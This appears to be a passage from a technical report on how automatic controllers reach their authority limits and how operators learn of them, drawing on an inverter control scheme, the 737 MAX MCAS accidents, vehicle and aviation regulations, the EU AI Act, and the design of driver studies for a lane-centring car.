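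One airliner's autopilot disconnected if the elevator's position differed from the commanded position, which could happen when a pilot pushed hard enough on the control column. A letter from the NTSB reproduces a warning to pilots not to overpower the autopilot, because it might disengage "with too much control input". A better design detects the operator's force while it is still small and reduces the controller's resistance as that force grows.

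A safety filter can oppose the driver in the same way. The filter described earlier rejects commands that would bring the car within 30 cm of a lane line. If the driver's signal passes through it, the driver can't cross the line to avoid a fallen branch. Letting the driver bypass the filter removes its protection against the driver's mistakes. For a car, a sensible compromise is to let the filter block the policy's commands but only warn about the driver's. A chemical plant may have limits that no operator should be able to override, such as the maximum pressure of a vessel. The team then has to tell operators which limits those are, so that operators don't waste time trying to override them.

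### Letting the operator set the margin

Dehghani and colleagues propose that the operator act before the controller saturates. Their controller adjusts the power supplied by an inverter, the device that connects solar panels or a battery to the grid, to keep the local voltage steady. The operator estimates how much of the inverter's capacity a fault has removed and sets a number, μ, that determines how strongly the controller holds back near its limit. The controller continues to regulate the voltage, since that task is much too fast for a person.

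The controller has a physical limit and, in the example, a reduced limit 15 per cent below it. Commands up to the reduced limit pass unchanged. Above it, the software shrinks the excess:

command = reduced limit + (wanted action − reduced limit) ÷ (1 + μ)

In the simulation, the physical limit is 0.7 of a reference power, so the reduced limit is 0.595. The table shows what happens if the adaptive controller commands 0.9.

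| μ | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | saturated |
| 1.2 | 0.734 | saturated |
| 2 | 0.697 | just inside the physical limit |
| 10 | 0.623 | about 11 per cent headroom |

A larger μ preserves more capacity for the next fault, but the voltage follows its target less closely. Dehghani and colleagues prove that the system stays stable and that the error between the voltage and the adjusted target tends to zero. Because the target has been adjusted, the voltage can still settle away from the value the operator originally wanted. They also state in the theorem that the command stays within the reduced limit, but they prove only that it stays within the physical limit, and only if μ is large enough, as the table illustrates.

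How large μ needs to be depends on how accurately the operator estimates the fault. The controller uses that estimate to rebuild its model of the inverter. If the estimate is wrong, the controller starts with the wrong settings and may call for larger actions, so a larger μ is needed to keep them inside the limit. The formula for the smallest safe μ includes the error in the estimate, which the operator doesn't know. An operator who is confidently wrong about the fault will therefore probably choose too small a μ. The cautious course is to set μ high after any unclear fault and accept poorer voltage control until the fault is better understood.

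The controller also weights the operator's estimate by a confidence factor based on experience and past results, and gives the remaining weight to the assumption that nothing is wrong. Suppose an inverter has lost half its capacity, the operator correctly reports this, and the confidence factor is 0.6. The controller then works with 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70 per cent of capacity. The factor protects against false reports of faults, but when a new operator correctly reports a serious fault, the controller dangerously overestimates the remaining capacity.

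In the simulation, the inverter loses half its capacity at 100 seconds and more at 150 seconds, and the load rises at 200 seconds. A simulated operator sets μ to 1.2 after the first fault and 10 after the second, and the voltage stays within its permitted range throughout. This operator identifies the first fault the moment it happens and is assumed to have enough experience to choose suitable values, so the result supports the control method but not the assumption that people could use it this well.

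Software could supply part of the estimate. In Dehghani and colleagues' model, a fault multiplies every action by the fraction of capacity that remains. If the controller commands 0.6 and a meter at the inverter reads 0.3, half the capacity is gone, and the software can show the operator that figure before they enter their own. The operator can then focus on what the meter can't measure, such as whether the fault is likely to get worse.

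## Writing the limits down and what the rules require

Operators need to know a controller's limits beforehand to decide how much margin to keep and when to override. A display shows only the present moment, so they have to learn those limits from documents and training. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know the limit of its automatic control. That limit increased during development, and people who needed the new figure did not receive it. The danger in that aircraft came from too much automatic authority rather than too little, but the same documentation failure could affect any controller.

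### How MCAS gained authority

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is flight-control software that Boeing added to the MAX to improve its handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the original version. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

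Boeing's first design could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6°. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° at low speed to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. The high-speed limit stayed almost the same, at 0.65°.

Even the 2.5° limit applied only to a single activation, so repeated activations could move the stabilizer to the end of its travel. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but doing so also reset MCAS, which moved the stabilizer again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back each time. If they trimmed back only partly, the next activation started further nose-down. The cockpit scale runs from 0°, fully nose-down, to about 17°, and the first MAX to crash took off with its stabilizer at 6.6°. From there, three full activations separated by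 brief touches of the switches could move it to fully nose-down.

Boeing had classed an uncommanded MCAS movement as a "major" hazard, a less severe class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and it kept that class after the increase. It reasoned that the worst case was at high speed, where the limit had hardly changed. Its simulator tests moved the stabilizer without simulating a failed sensor, so the pilots did not face the false warnings that a faulty sensor produces. Accounts differ on whether the tests covered the larger movement. KNKT records that pilots tried the full low-speed command in Boeing's simulator and rated it minor. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says investigators found that Boeing had tested neither the full 2.5° at low speed nor repeated activations.

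### What pilots and regulators knew

The flight manual and pilot training contained no information about MCAS. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer and follow the existing checklist for that failure, which uses two switches to cut power to the trim motor.

Certification rule 25.1585 may even discourage fuller manuals. It requires procedures for malfunctions but excludes information "not under the control of the crew". A manufacturer could read that as a reason to leave out a function that acts by itself.

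Regulators knew more about MCAS than pilots did, but too little to assess it properly. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that an international panel of aviation authorities found Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators on MCAS. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about what the system did to assess Boeing's certification plans properly. Indonesia's aviation authority had discussed MCAS with Boeing during a familiarisation session in April 2017, so at least one foreign regulator knew it existed. But a regulator can't judge such a function without knowing how far it can move the stabilizer, what triggers it and how often it can repeat.

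### Lion Air Flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a left-hand sensor that read 21° too high. It crashed into the sea 11 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board.

The captain's control column began to vibrate, warning of a stall, as the nose wheel left the runway. The two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew raised the flaps, the stabilizer moved from 6.1 to 3.8 in about ten seconds. The captain called for some flap again, and MCAS stayed off for more than two and a half minutes because it worked only with the flaps fully up. The pilots had no way of knowing that extending the flaps had stopped it. The flaps then went back up, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS resumed.

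KNKT lists 21 activations over about the next five minutes, and the crew trimmed back after each one. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The investigators' timeline does not record the captain explaining how he had been countering the movement. The table shows the events that followed.

| Local time | Nose-down movement | Stabilizer position | First officer's pull on the column |
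|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 | not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 06:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 06:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 06:31:54 | recording ends | – | – |

These four activations lasted a total of 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed back for about ten seconds. In certification tests, the pull required of a pilot may not exceed 75 lb for a short time, using both hands, or 10 lb for a long time.

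The stabilizer's movement didn't look like the runaway that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise, because it stopped whenever they trimmed and started again seconds later. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabilizer from moving nose-down. Boeing disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS could not work otherwise.

A crew could survive the fault without knowing about MCAS, however. The crew on the same aircraft's previous flight had the same fault, stopped the movement with the cutout switches and landed in Jakarta. They did not report that the column had vibrated or that they had used the switches, so the next crew had to diagnose the problem for themselves.

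### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Pilots had more information by the time of the second accident. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add runaway-trim procedures to the MAX's flight manual (FAA, *Joint Authorities Technical Review*, 2019). On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

The preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators (2019) describes another false reading from the left-hand sensor. After two nose-down movements, the pilots called for the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim they needed to raise the nose. The first officer tried to trim manually and said it wasn't working. The engines were still near take-off thrust and the aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the manual trim wheel harder to turn. Shortly before the crash, the electric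 trim worked again, which suggests that someone had switched it back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

The crew knew which switches to use, but once they had switched off the motor, they couldn't move the stabilizer back. Instructions for disconnecting a controller therefore also need to cover what the operator can still move afterwards, and under what conditions.

### Disclosure among the other causes

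The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) distinguishes faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers from a lack of transparency by its management and poor oversight by the FAA. The Indonesian investigators also faulted Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a supplier, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019). The investigators wrote of the design that "a fail-safe design concept and redundant system should have been necessary".

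A better design for MCAS would have prevented more than better documents. If Boeing had made MCAS compare both sensors, even with the same manual, a single bad reading could not have pushed the nose down, and neither accident would have happened in the same way. A full description in the manual would have helped some crews recognise MCAS sooner, but a bad sensor would still have set it off. The documents could have helped most during development, when people were deciding how serious a failure would be and what training pilots needed.

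The redesign reflects this order of importance. The FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. The new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the column. Pilots now train on the system, including in a simulator. The new limit is much easier to explain than the old one, because a pilot can understand that the column can always overpower MCAS without knowing what 2.5° of stabilizer movement does to an aircraft.

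### What belongs on a limits sheet

For each limit, a useful limits sheet gives the value with its units, the conditions that tighten the limit, and by how much they tighten it. It also lists what the operator will see, what the controller will do next, what the operator can do, and which software version the sheet describes.

The sheet below is for the invented lane-centring car with driving software 4.2 and steering firmware 1.7. The values are for a dry, level road at 108 km/h unless the table gives other conditions.

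| Limit | What tightens it | What the driver sees | What the car does next | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornering: 3.0 m/s², or curves down to 300 m | Hot motor: 2.0 m/s². Hot motor and full load: 1.6 m/s² | Bar reaches the mark; "Steer left" or "Steer right" | Keeps steering at the limit until the driver steers | Slow down before the curve; steer by hand once in it |
| Cornering on packed snow: 2.0 m/s², or curves down to 450 m | Ice, worn tyres | Wide shaded band; "Slippery curve" and a speed | Keeps steering at the limit until the driver steers | Slow down before the curve; turning the wheel further won't help |
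| Change in cornering: 5 m/s² each second | Weak steering motor | No alert | Runs up to 0.6 m wide where a 360 m curve begins suddenly, then recovers | Keep both hands on the wheel |
| Wheel angle: 2°, or curves down to 77 m; tightest limit below 55 km/h | Nothing | Bar reaches the mark; "Steer left" or "Steer right" | Keeps steering at the limit until the driver steers | Steer by hand |

The sheet should also record how and when the team measured each value. If a condition in the second column has no figure, the team still needs to test it.

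Many manuals instead list conditions without numbers, as openpilot's published limitations do. The lists are accurate, but they don't distinguish a condition that makes no difference from one that halves the available steering. For the example car, a manual could correctly list "heavy loads and high temperatures" without showing that a full load matters only when the motor is hot. Such a warning wouldn't help a buyer compare two cars or an engineer set the scale of a display.

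Most drivers don't know the radius of a curve, so they need a shorter version. It could explain that the car may need help in tight bends, more often in hot weather with a full load, and show a picture of the alert.

### UN rules for cars

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including systems like the example car's that only steer. A carmaker declares to the approval authority the maximum lateral acceleration up to which its system will keep a car in its lane. This figure may not exceed 3 m/s². Between 100 and 130 km/h it must be at least 0.8 m/s², the value requested by the carmakers' association OICA. The regulation also requires a warning when the system has reached its boundary, the driver isn't steering and a front tyre starts to cross the lane line. The warning must be visible and include a sound or vibration, and the system must keep assisting.

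On the 250 m curve, a driver who starts to steer one second after that warning will already be 1.3 m over the line.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist with both steering and speed. It requires a similar warning at the line, and an earlier one when the system identifies that the car is approaching a boundary. The system "shall inform the driver of this with appropriate lead time", but the regulation doesn't define "appropriate". The system must also be able to slow down for curves, which would remove much of the example car's difficulty.

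The ceiling on sideways acceleration is again 3 m/s², and the acceleration may change by no more than 5 m/s² each second, averaged over half a second. A system may exceed the ceiling if it shows the driver the situation that calls for it, no inattention warning is active, the car is within the speed limit and the driver can still control it. The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag.

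Under Regulation 171, the maker declares the system's lateral limits to the approval authority as figures for each speed range. The maker must also give drivers free material on the system's limits, in language a non-technical reader can understand, but this material doesn't have to include the figures. Publishing them would take the maker little work, since it has already measured them.

The declared figure is also not a guarantee. As the regulation allows, bad weather, different tyres or a sloping road may prevent a system from achieving it. A system counts as having a declared capability if it succeeds in at least 90 per cent of the relevant tests. A driver who treats the figure as a guarantee could therefore be worse informed than one who has never seen it, unless the conditions that affect it are shown beside it.

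Regulation 171 contains two instructions that could conflict at the steering limit. If a system detects that it has exceeded a boundary, it must go into standby and end its assistance in a way the driver can control. But when a tyre starts to cross the lane line at a boundary, the system must avoid a "sudden loss of steering support" and keep assisting as far as it can. If the only problem is that the system cannot steer hard enough for a curve, the second instruction is safer, as the earlier handover calculations show. The maker must describe its choice to the approval authority, so an approver can ask to see it tested on a curve.

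Both regulations apply to learned controllers, but neither gives a method for finding a limit that comes from training. Under Regulation 171, the maker must document any declared boundary that the system can't detect, and must justify why the system is still safe. But a maker can't declare a boundary that nobody has discovered. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an April 2026 proposal would clarify the rules on detecting boundaries and on the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms, which presumably include learned policies. The United Nations (2025) had already given notice of other amendments, so a buyer should ask which version of the regulation a car meets.

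### FAA guidance on autopilots

The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1329-1C addresses autopilots that use up their authority without alerting the crew. It recommends that manufacturers consider alerts for three conditions: a sustained sideways control command, a sustained need for pitch trim, and a bank or pitch angle beyond what the autopilot should normally reach. The first alert would have covered China Airlines Flight 006, and the third is close to what the NTSB asked for in recommendation A-98-98. An alert should come early enough for the crew to disconnect the autopilot and take over before the autopilot disconnects by itself. The underlying rule also requires a visual and audible warning once the autopilot has disconnected.

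The circular describes one acceptable way to meet the rule, so a manufacturer may propose another. It lets manufacturers set the alert thresholds and cautions against nuisance alerts. It covers what pilots learn during the flight, and it doesn't recommend that manufacturers publish the autopilot's authority as a figure. It also would have done little about MCAS, because MCAS worked only with the autopilot off.

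Much of this guidance also applies to learned controllers, because a monitor can measure a sustained command no matter what software produces it. For a policy that switches rapidly between extremes, the monitor would have to average the commands first.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them instructions covering each system's capabilities and limitations. The instructions must include the system's expected accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, monitor it, override it and stop it safely. Neither article sets a unit or threshold for remaining authority or specifically requires an alert at saturation.

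The stop function needs careful design because abruptly stopping a controller that is holding a correction also removes the correction. The Act calls for a halt in a safe state, so the designer has to work out which state is safe when the controller is at its limit and how the controller can reach it.

These articles will apply to software that acts as a safety component in electricity supply, which could include the learned grid agents described earlier. They don't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own approval laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws.

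According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments have also postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

| Rule | Disclosure in advance | Indication during use | Left open for learned controllers |
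|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79 | Lateral limit, to the approval authority | Warning as a tyre crosses the line | How to find a limit that comes from training |
| UN Regulation 171 | Figures to the authority, explanations to drivers | Warnings when approaching and reaching a boundary | Limits that nobody has discovered; how repeatable the behaviour must be |
| AC 25.1329-1C | No figure for the autopilot's authority | Recommended alerts before disconnection | How to treat commands that switch rapidly |
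| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Limitations, to the organisation using the system | Means to monitor, override and stop; no specific alert | How to measure and show remaining authority |

### When an update changes the limit

Suppose the example car's maker retrains the policy to give a smoother ride. In version 4.3, the policy never commands more than 2.5 m/s², although the cap in the code is still 3.0. The tightest curve the car can take at 108 km/h goes from 300 m to 360 m. A commuter's regular 321 m bend needs 2.8 m/s². The old version handled it every day, but the new one falls 0.3 m/s² short, and the outer wheels reach the line in about 2.4 seconds. The driver has learned from experience to trust the car on this bend, which makes matters worse.

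An engineer comparing the two versions of the code would find no changed limit, because only the network's weights are different.

Regulation 171 requires an identifier for the software relevant to a car's approval, and the maker must notify the authority of modifications to the approved type. If the authority considers a change unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects, it may record a revision without asking for new tests. Detecting the lower limit therefore depends on the maker's own testing. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, also requires makers to be able to inform users about changes to a vehicle's functions. "Smoother steering" would truthfully describe version 4.3, but it would not warn the commuter about the lower limit before the bend.

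An increase can matter just as much, as the growth of MCAS's authority showed. A learned policy that starts using more of its permitted range could likewise invalidate a safety analysis based on its earlier behaviour, even if the caps in the code stay the same.

The MAX also shows how software can unintentionally differ from the documents that describe it. Boeing's requirements specified an AOA DISAGREE message on every aircraft when the two angle sensors differed by at least 10° for ten seconds. The software that Boeing received showed the message only if the airline had bought an optional angle indicator, which about 20 per cent had. KNKT reports that Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety and planned a correction for 2020. Lion Air's pilots' handbook contained a checklist for the message, but the airline had not bought the indicator, so its aircraft could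 not display the message even with a 21° difference between the sensors.

The maker of a learned controller can guard against such gaps by repeating the steering sweep described earlier for every release, with the policy driving. If the limit has moved by more than a set amount, perhaps 0.2 m/s², the team should update the limits sheet, the display and the alerts before the release. The car can then show a short message the first time the driver switches the system on, such as "This update steers less in tight bends." These messages should cover only changes drivers could notice on the road, because drivers may stop reading them if they appear too often.

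### The objection that nobody reads manuals

Critics of more documentation have good evidence. UNECE concedes in the introduction to Regulation 171 that neither the regulation nor the authorities can guarantee that drivers will read and understand the material. In the NHTSA study described earlier, only two owners understood that their cruise control didn't detect stopped vehicles.

The Lion Air recording shows that even trained professionals can struggle to use a document under pressure. The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist at 06:24:05. The first officer couldn't find it and later told the captain there wasn't one. At 06:25:17, 72 seconds after the request, he started reading it from page 10.1. He was still working through it almost three minutes later, while MCAS kept moving the stabilizer. It was also the wrong checklist for stopping that movement. Adding a page about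 MCAS to the handbook would not have made the right page easier to find.

A limits sheet is mainly for people who have time to read it, since a driver in the middle of a bend would have little use for it. The engineer who programs the display needs the limit to place the mark on the bar, an approver needs it to choose the test curves, and a fleet buyer needs it to compare cars. They can also check a number, which they couldn't do with a warning about "sharp curves". If the sheet gives a limit of 3.0 m/s² and a test car reaches only 2.5, the approver has found a fault.

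Professional readers can miss the significance of a figure too, as Boeing's reassessment of the MCAS hazard showed. The sheet therefore needs to be part of the release process, so that a changed value triggers a new test even if nobody sees why the change matters.

Operator training should cover fewer facts and choose them better. The most useful facts are the ones operators can't work out from the machine's behaviour in time. The Lion Air crew, for example, could have used the fact that MCAS works only with the flaps up. The driver of the example car needs to know that the car will keep steering in a bend that is too tight for it, and that turning the wheel adds to the car's steering effort. A dealer can demonstrate this quickly on a test drive.

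## Testing whether operators are less surprised

A driver is surprised when the car runs wide on a bend they expected it to take. A good display, well-timed alerts and an accurate limits sheet should make this rarer. To find out whether they do, a team has to put people in the driver's seat and measure what they expect and how they act.

### Five measures

| What the team wants to know | Measure | In the invented lane-centring car |
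|---|---|---|
| Do drivers predict the limit? | Average of (stated probability − outcome)² | Pause before a bend and ask how likely the car is to stay in its lane |
| How soon do they act? | Lead time: moment of saturation − moment the driver first brakes or steers | Steering by hand on the 250 m curve works only up to 1.37 s after saturation |
| How well do they recover? | Furthest distance from the lane's centre | The outer wheels cross the line at 0.9 m |
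| How often do they step in needlessly? | Interventions per 100 bends within the limit | Braking on a 360 m curve with a cool motor |
| Does reliance match capability? | Share of bends beyond the limit where they step in − share within it | 100 points is perfect; 0 means no discrimination |

The first measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the car stays in its lane and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose a driver gives a car travelling at 108 km/h a 90 per cent chance of staying in its lane on a 310 m curve and an 80 per cent chance on a 290 m curve. If the car stays in its lane only on the 310 m curve, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.64, which average 0.325. A driver who answered "50 per cent" both times would have scored 0.25.

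The team needs a rule for scoring lead time when a driver never acts. If three of 20 drivers do nothing and the team averages the other 17, the result excludes the worst failures. Ranking the inactive drivers last and comparing medians includes them.

The last two measures guard against a display that reduces surprise by frightening people. Drivers who brake for every bend are never surprised, but they also get little use from the car.

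### Drivers who act before the alert

*Evaluation of Adaptive Cruise Control Interface Requirements* (Moeckli, Brown and colleagues, 2015), an NHTSA study of early adopters, gives real values for some of these measures. In the study, 24 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control each drove a moving simulator for about half an hour. Each met 14 events, including cars that braked, a car that cut in and, at the end, a stopped vehicle.

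Drivers stepped in on 67 of the 71 occasions (94 per cent) when the car ahead braked too hard for the ACC, and on 15 of the 72 occasions (21 per cent) when it braked gently and the ACC could handle it. The difference between these rates gives a reliance score of about 74 points.

The study planned 96 events that should have set off the ACC's alert. The alert sounded in only 17, because most drivers had already switched the ACC off. In nine of those 17, the driver was already responding, so only eight alerts could have prompted anyone to act. A team testing an alert should expect that in most of its planned events, attentive drivers will act before the alert sounds.

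### Knowing, liking and doing

Only two of the 24 ACC owners knew that their ACC ignored stopped vehicles, and 18 of the other 22 thought it would slow down or stop for one. Yet 21 of the 24 dealt with the stopped vehicle in good time. The three who acted too late included one of the two who had answered correctly. He tried to slow down using the ACC, and did not recognise his mistake when he watched the video afterwards.

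Both owners with the right answer had driven their cars for 20,000 miles or less. None of the 16 owners with more experience knew it, yet their overall trust in ACC averaged about 85 out of 100, compared with 57 in the least experienced group. Experience seems to have made these drivers worse as measured by knowledge and trust, but the least experienced group was the only one to respond late to the stopped vehicle or miss any alerts. These findings are tentative because each group had only seven to nine people, but they show how a questionnaire and a drive can lead to opposite conclusions about whether experience helps.

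The UK government's evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, also reports that drivers are unsure what driver assistance systems can do and overestimate them. Training helps with some of this. In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, with either a simple or a complex instrument display. Half received an introduction to the display first.

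The introduction helped people recognise when lane centring was temporarily inactive and why. It did not help them recognise when the ACC had adjusted the speed or detected a car ahead, and the choice of display made no difference to either. Mueller and colleagues conclude that basic training improves the detection of notifications that may call for action, but not of information that is always on the screen. A headroom bar is always on the screen, so its designers can't count on a short introduction to get people to read it. However, the participants weren't driving and couldn't learn from the display by feeling the car respond.

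Drivers' preferences are an even weaker guide. In *Usability testing of three visual HMIs for assisted driving*, Perrier, Louw and Carsten tested three ACC displays on 23 drivers in a basic simulator. One display had a coloured strip on the speedometer that was meant to show the range of speeds at which the system would keep working and, while the driver was changing the set speed, the range available to choose from. These two ranges differed for 12 drivers, and only four of them worked out what the strip meant. Yet 17 of the 22 drivers interviewed preferred the strip to the alternative.

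Drivers split 11 to 11 between a hollow and a grey symbol for "no car detected ahead". The hollow symbol took longer to read, with a median of 672 milliseconds against 600 for the grey one. Perrier and colleagues never tested drivers in a situation beyond the system's range, and they acknowledge that a traffic jam would have shown whether the strip changed anyone's behaviour.

### Measuring the takeover itself

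A driver who notices the limit still has to recover the car, and hand position makes a large difference. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* (Garbacik, Mastory and colleagues, 2021) tested 61 drivers on a closed track at up to 110 km/h. The modified Jeep Cherokee steered itself and sometimes applied an unexpected, wrong steering torque. Drivers with at least one hand on the wheel could recover from a torque that rose to 1.7 newton metres in about a third of a second (5 newton metres per second). Those figures apply to that car and to wrong steering, not weak steering, but any test of a takeover needs to control or record hand position.

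In experiments with steering automation that failed without warning, the size of the failure and the driver's mental load also affected how quickly drivers responded, how much their response times varied and how they corrected the car's path (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020, *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*). A test on one bend with an idle driver therefore measures the response under only one set of conditions.

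*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested displays during failures of this kind. Each of the 48 drivers met six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out, that the simulated car neither handled nor warned them about. One group had no extra display. The others saw the objects the car had detected, the path it planned to take, or both, drawn over the view of the road.

Drivers who saw the detected objects reported being more aware of the situation than those without a display. Trust rose by 21 points in the group that saw both, in a sample whose average trust score was only 46. But the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time, which they did in about 85 per cent of cases. Further analysis suggested a display might help indirectly by improving awareness.

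Higher trust without a clear improvement in takeovers would worry a designer, but it doesn't prove that the displays failed. Wang and colleagues calculate that they had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The study also couldn't measure recovery, because the simulator paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel by 10° or pressed the brake a tenth of the way. It counted a takeover as a success if the driver did either in time. On the 250 m curve, a driver could meet that standard and still cross the line.

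### Studies with learned controllers

Several recent robot studies involve learned policies or learned alerts, though their robots get stuck or become uncertain rather than run out of authority. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised simulated robots during training, over about 2,000 attempts at three tasks. The operators tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, judged against a fully trained policy. Because interventions don't always improve on the robot's action, a team should score what the operator did as well as when they stepped in.

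*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) compared a learned alert rule with a fixed threshold and with no alerts. The learned rule produced the lowest workload and the most progress per alert, but trust and the perceived usefulness of the alerts did not differ significantly. People mostly decided when to step in by watching whether the robot slowed down, stopped or retraced its path. A lane-centring car gives no such sign before it saturates, so these results may overstate how well operators would supervise one.

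*REALM* (2025) trained a robot arm on 1,500 simulated movements. During the user study, the software generated 50 possible continuations at a time to estimate how much help the robot needed, and coloured lights near the gripper showed the person what kind of help to give. People had to give less input and completed the work faster. However, they could not take over on their own initiative, and the study leaves to future versions the problem of a "mistakenly confident" robot, which is the case most likely to surprise a supervisor.

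### Tests that make drivers look too good

People who expect a failure catch it sooner. Wang and colleagues gave every driver a practice failure before the experiment, and participants in *MILE* (2025) watched a robot's policy three times before supervising it, so that they knew its abilities. Both steps are reasonable for comparing people with equal knowledge, but a buyer who has never felt the car run wide doesn't have that knowledge. A team could copy a small deception used by Moeckli and colleagues, who told drivers that the half-hour drive would last an hour so that nobody would be on guard for a final event.

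Failures are also far too frequent in the laboratory, as they were in Seppelt and Lee's first ACC experiment. People in *MILE* intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time, whereas a commuter's car might reach its limit twice a year.

Short tests miss what people do once they are comfortable. *Finding windows of opportunity* studied how drivers adapt to the attention reminders in partially automated cars. Drivers learned to respond faster, so fewer reminders escalated in the second half of the study. Over the same period, they also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities, which set off more first reminders. Measuring only response time would have suggested that drivers were steadily improving.

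Early benefits can also give way to new problems. In *Supporting drivers of partially automated cars*, an in-car tutor taught drivers when to use the automation, while a control group read a brochure. The tutored drivers used it more correctly and took over better in the first of three sessions, and they relied on it inappropriately less often throughout. By the last session they showed some under-trust, which a single-session test would have missed.

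### A test plan for the lane-centring car

Seppelt and Lee set a useful precedent by comparing continuous information with discrete warnings. The team testing the invented car needs three groups, because both the bar and the early alert inform the driver before the bend.

| Group | Sound and "Take control" at saturation | Early alert with a speed | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional warning | yes | no | no |
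| Early alert | yes | yes | no |
| Early alert and bar | yes | yes | yes |

If the second group does much better than the first, earlier warning is valuable. Any difference between the second and third groups comes from the bar.

The team recruits ordinary drivers, assigns them to groups at random and tells them the study is about comfort on a commute. Every driver gets the short explanation a dealer would give, but no practice failure. An ethics board has to approve the concealment, and the team explains it to each driver afterwards.

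Each person makes five half-hour drives in a simulator over two weeks, listening to the radio or a podcast. The first four drives contain about 60 bends that use between 20 and 97 per cent of the steering limit, but none that exceed it. In the fifth, the car meets the 250 m curve at 108 km/h. This is the only event that can truly surprise the driver, so the main result is whether the outer wheels cross the line there. The team also records lead time, distance from the centre, hand position and where the driver is looking.

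Ten minutes later, the car reaches a second 250 m curve in fog. The camera detects it too late for an early alert, and the outline disappears from the bar. Drivers now have to rely on what they have learned about the car. If people do learn where the limit is by watching a bar for months, even two weeks should give the third group a small advantage on this curve.

Asking people to predict the limit would reveal the purpose of the study, so a separate 20 drivers in each group answer those questions after the fourth drive and skip the fifth. The simulation pauses before 12 new bends, six of them beyond the limit. Two of the bends are the same 360 m curve, shown once with a cool motor, which can handle it, and once with a hot one, which can't. Drivers who read the bar should give different answers for these two, whereas those who judge by the look of the road will give the same answer twice.

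Before collecting any data, the team writes down what counts as success. A sensible rule is that the new design must reduce line crossings without adding more than five needless interventions per 100 bends. Any simulator result about steering by hand then needs checking on a closed track with a second set of controls, because a simulator can't fully reproduce the forces on the driver.

### How many drivers

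The number of drivers depends mostly on how rare the outcome is. If a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of another have the outcome, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. The rates below are assumptions.

| Outcome on the first 250 m curve | Comparison group | New design | Drivers per group |
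|---|---|---|---|
| Outer wheels cross the line | 40% | 20% | 79 |
| Outer wheels cross the line | 20% | 10% | 197 |
| Collision | 2% | 1% | 2,316 |

Every row assumes that the design halves the risk. Detecting that reduction in collisions would require 4,632 drivers across two groups and, at two and a half hours each, more than 11,000 hours of driving. Line crossings are a practical substitute. With 79 drivers in each of three groups, the team can detect a fall from 40 to 20 per cent between the first two groups. If the bar reduces the rate further, from 20 to 10 per cent, the team will probably not detect it with groups of this size.

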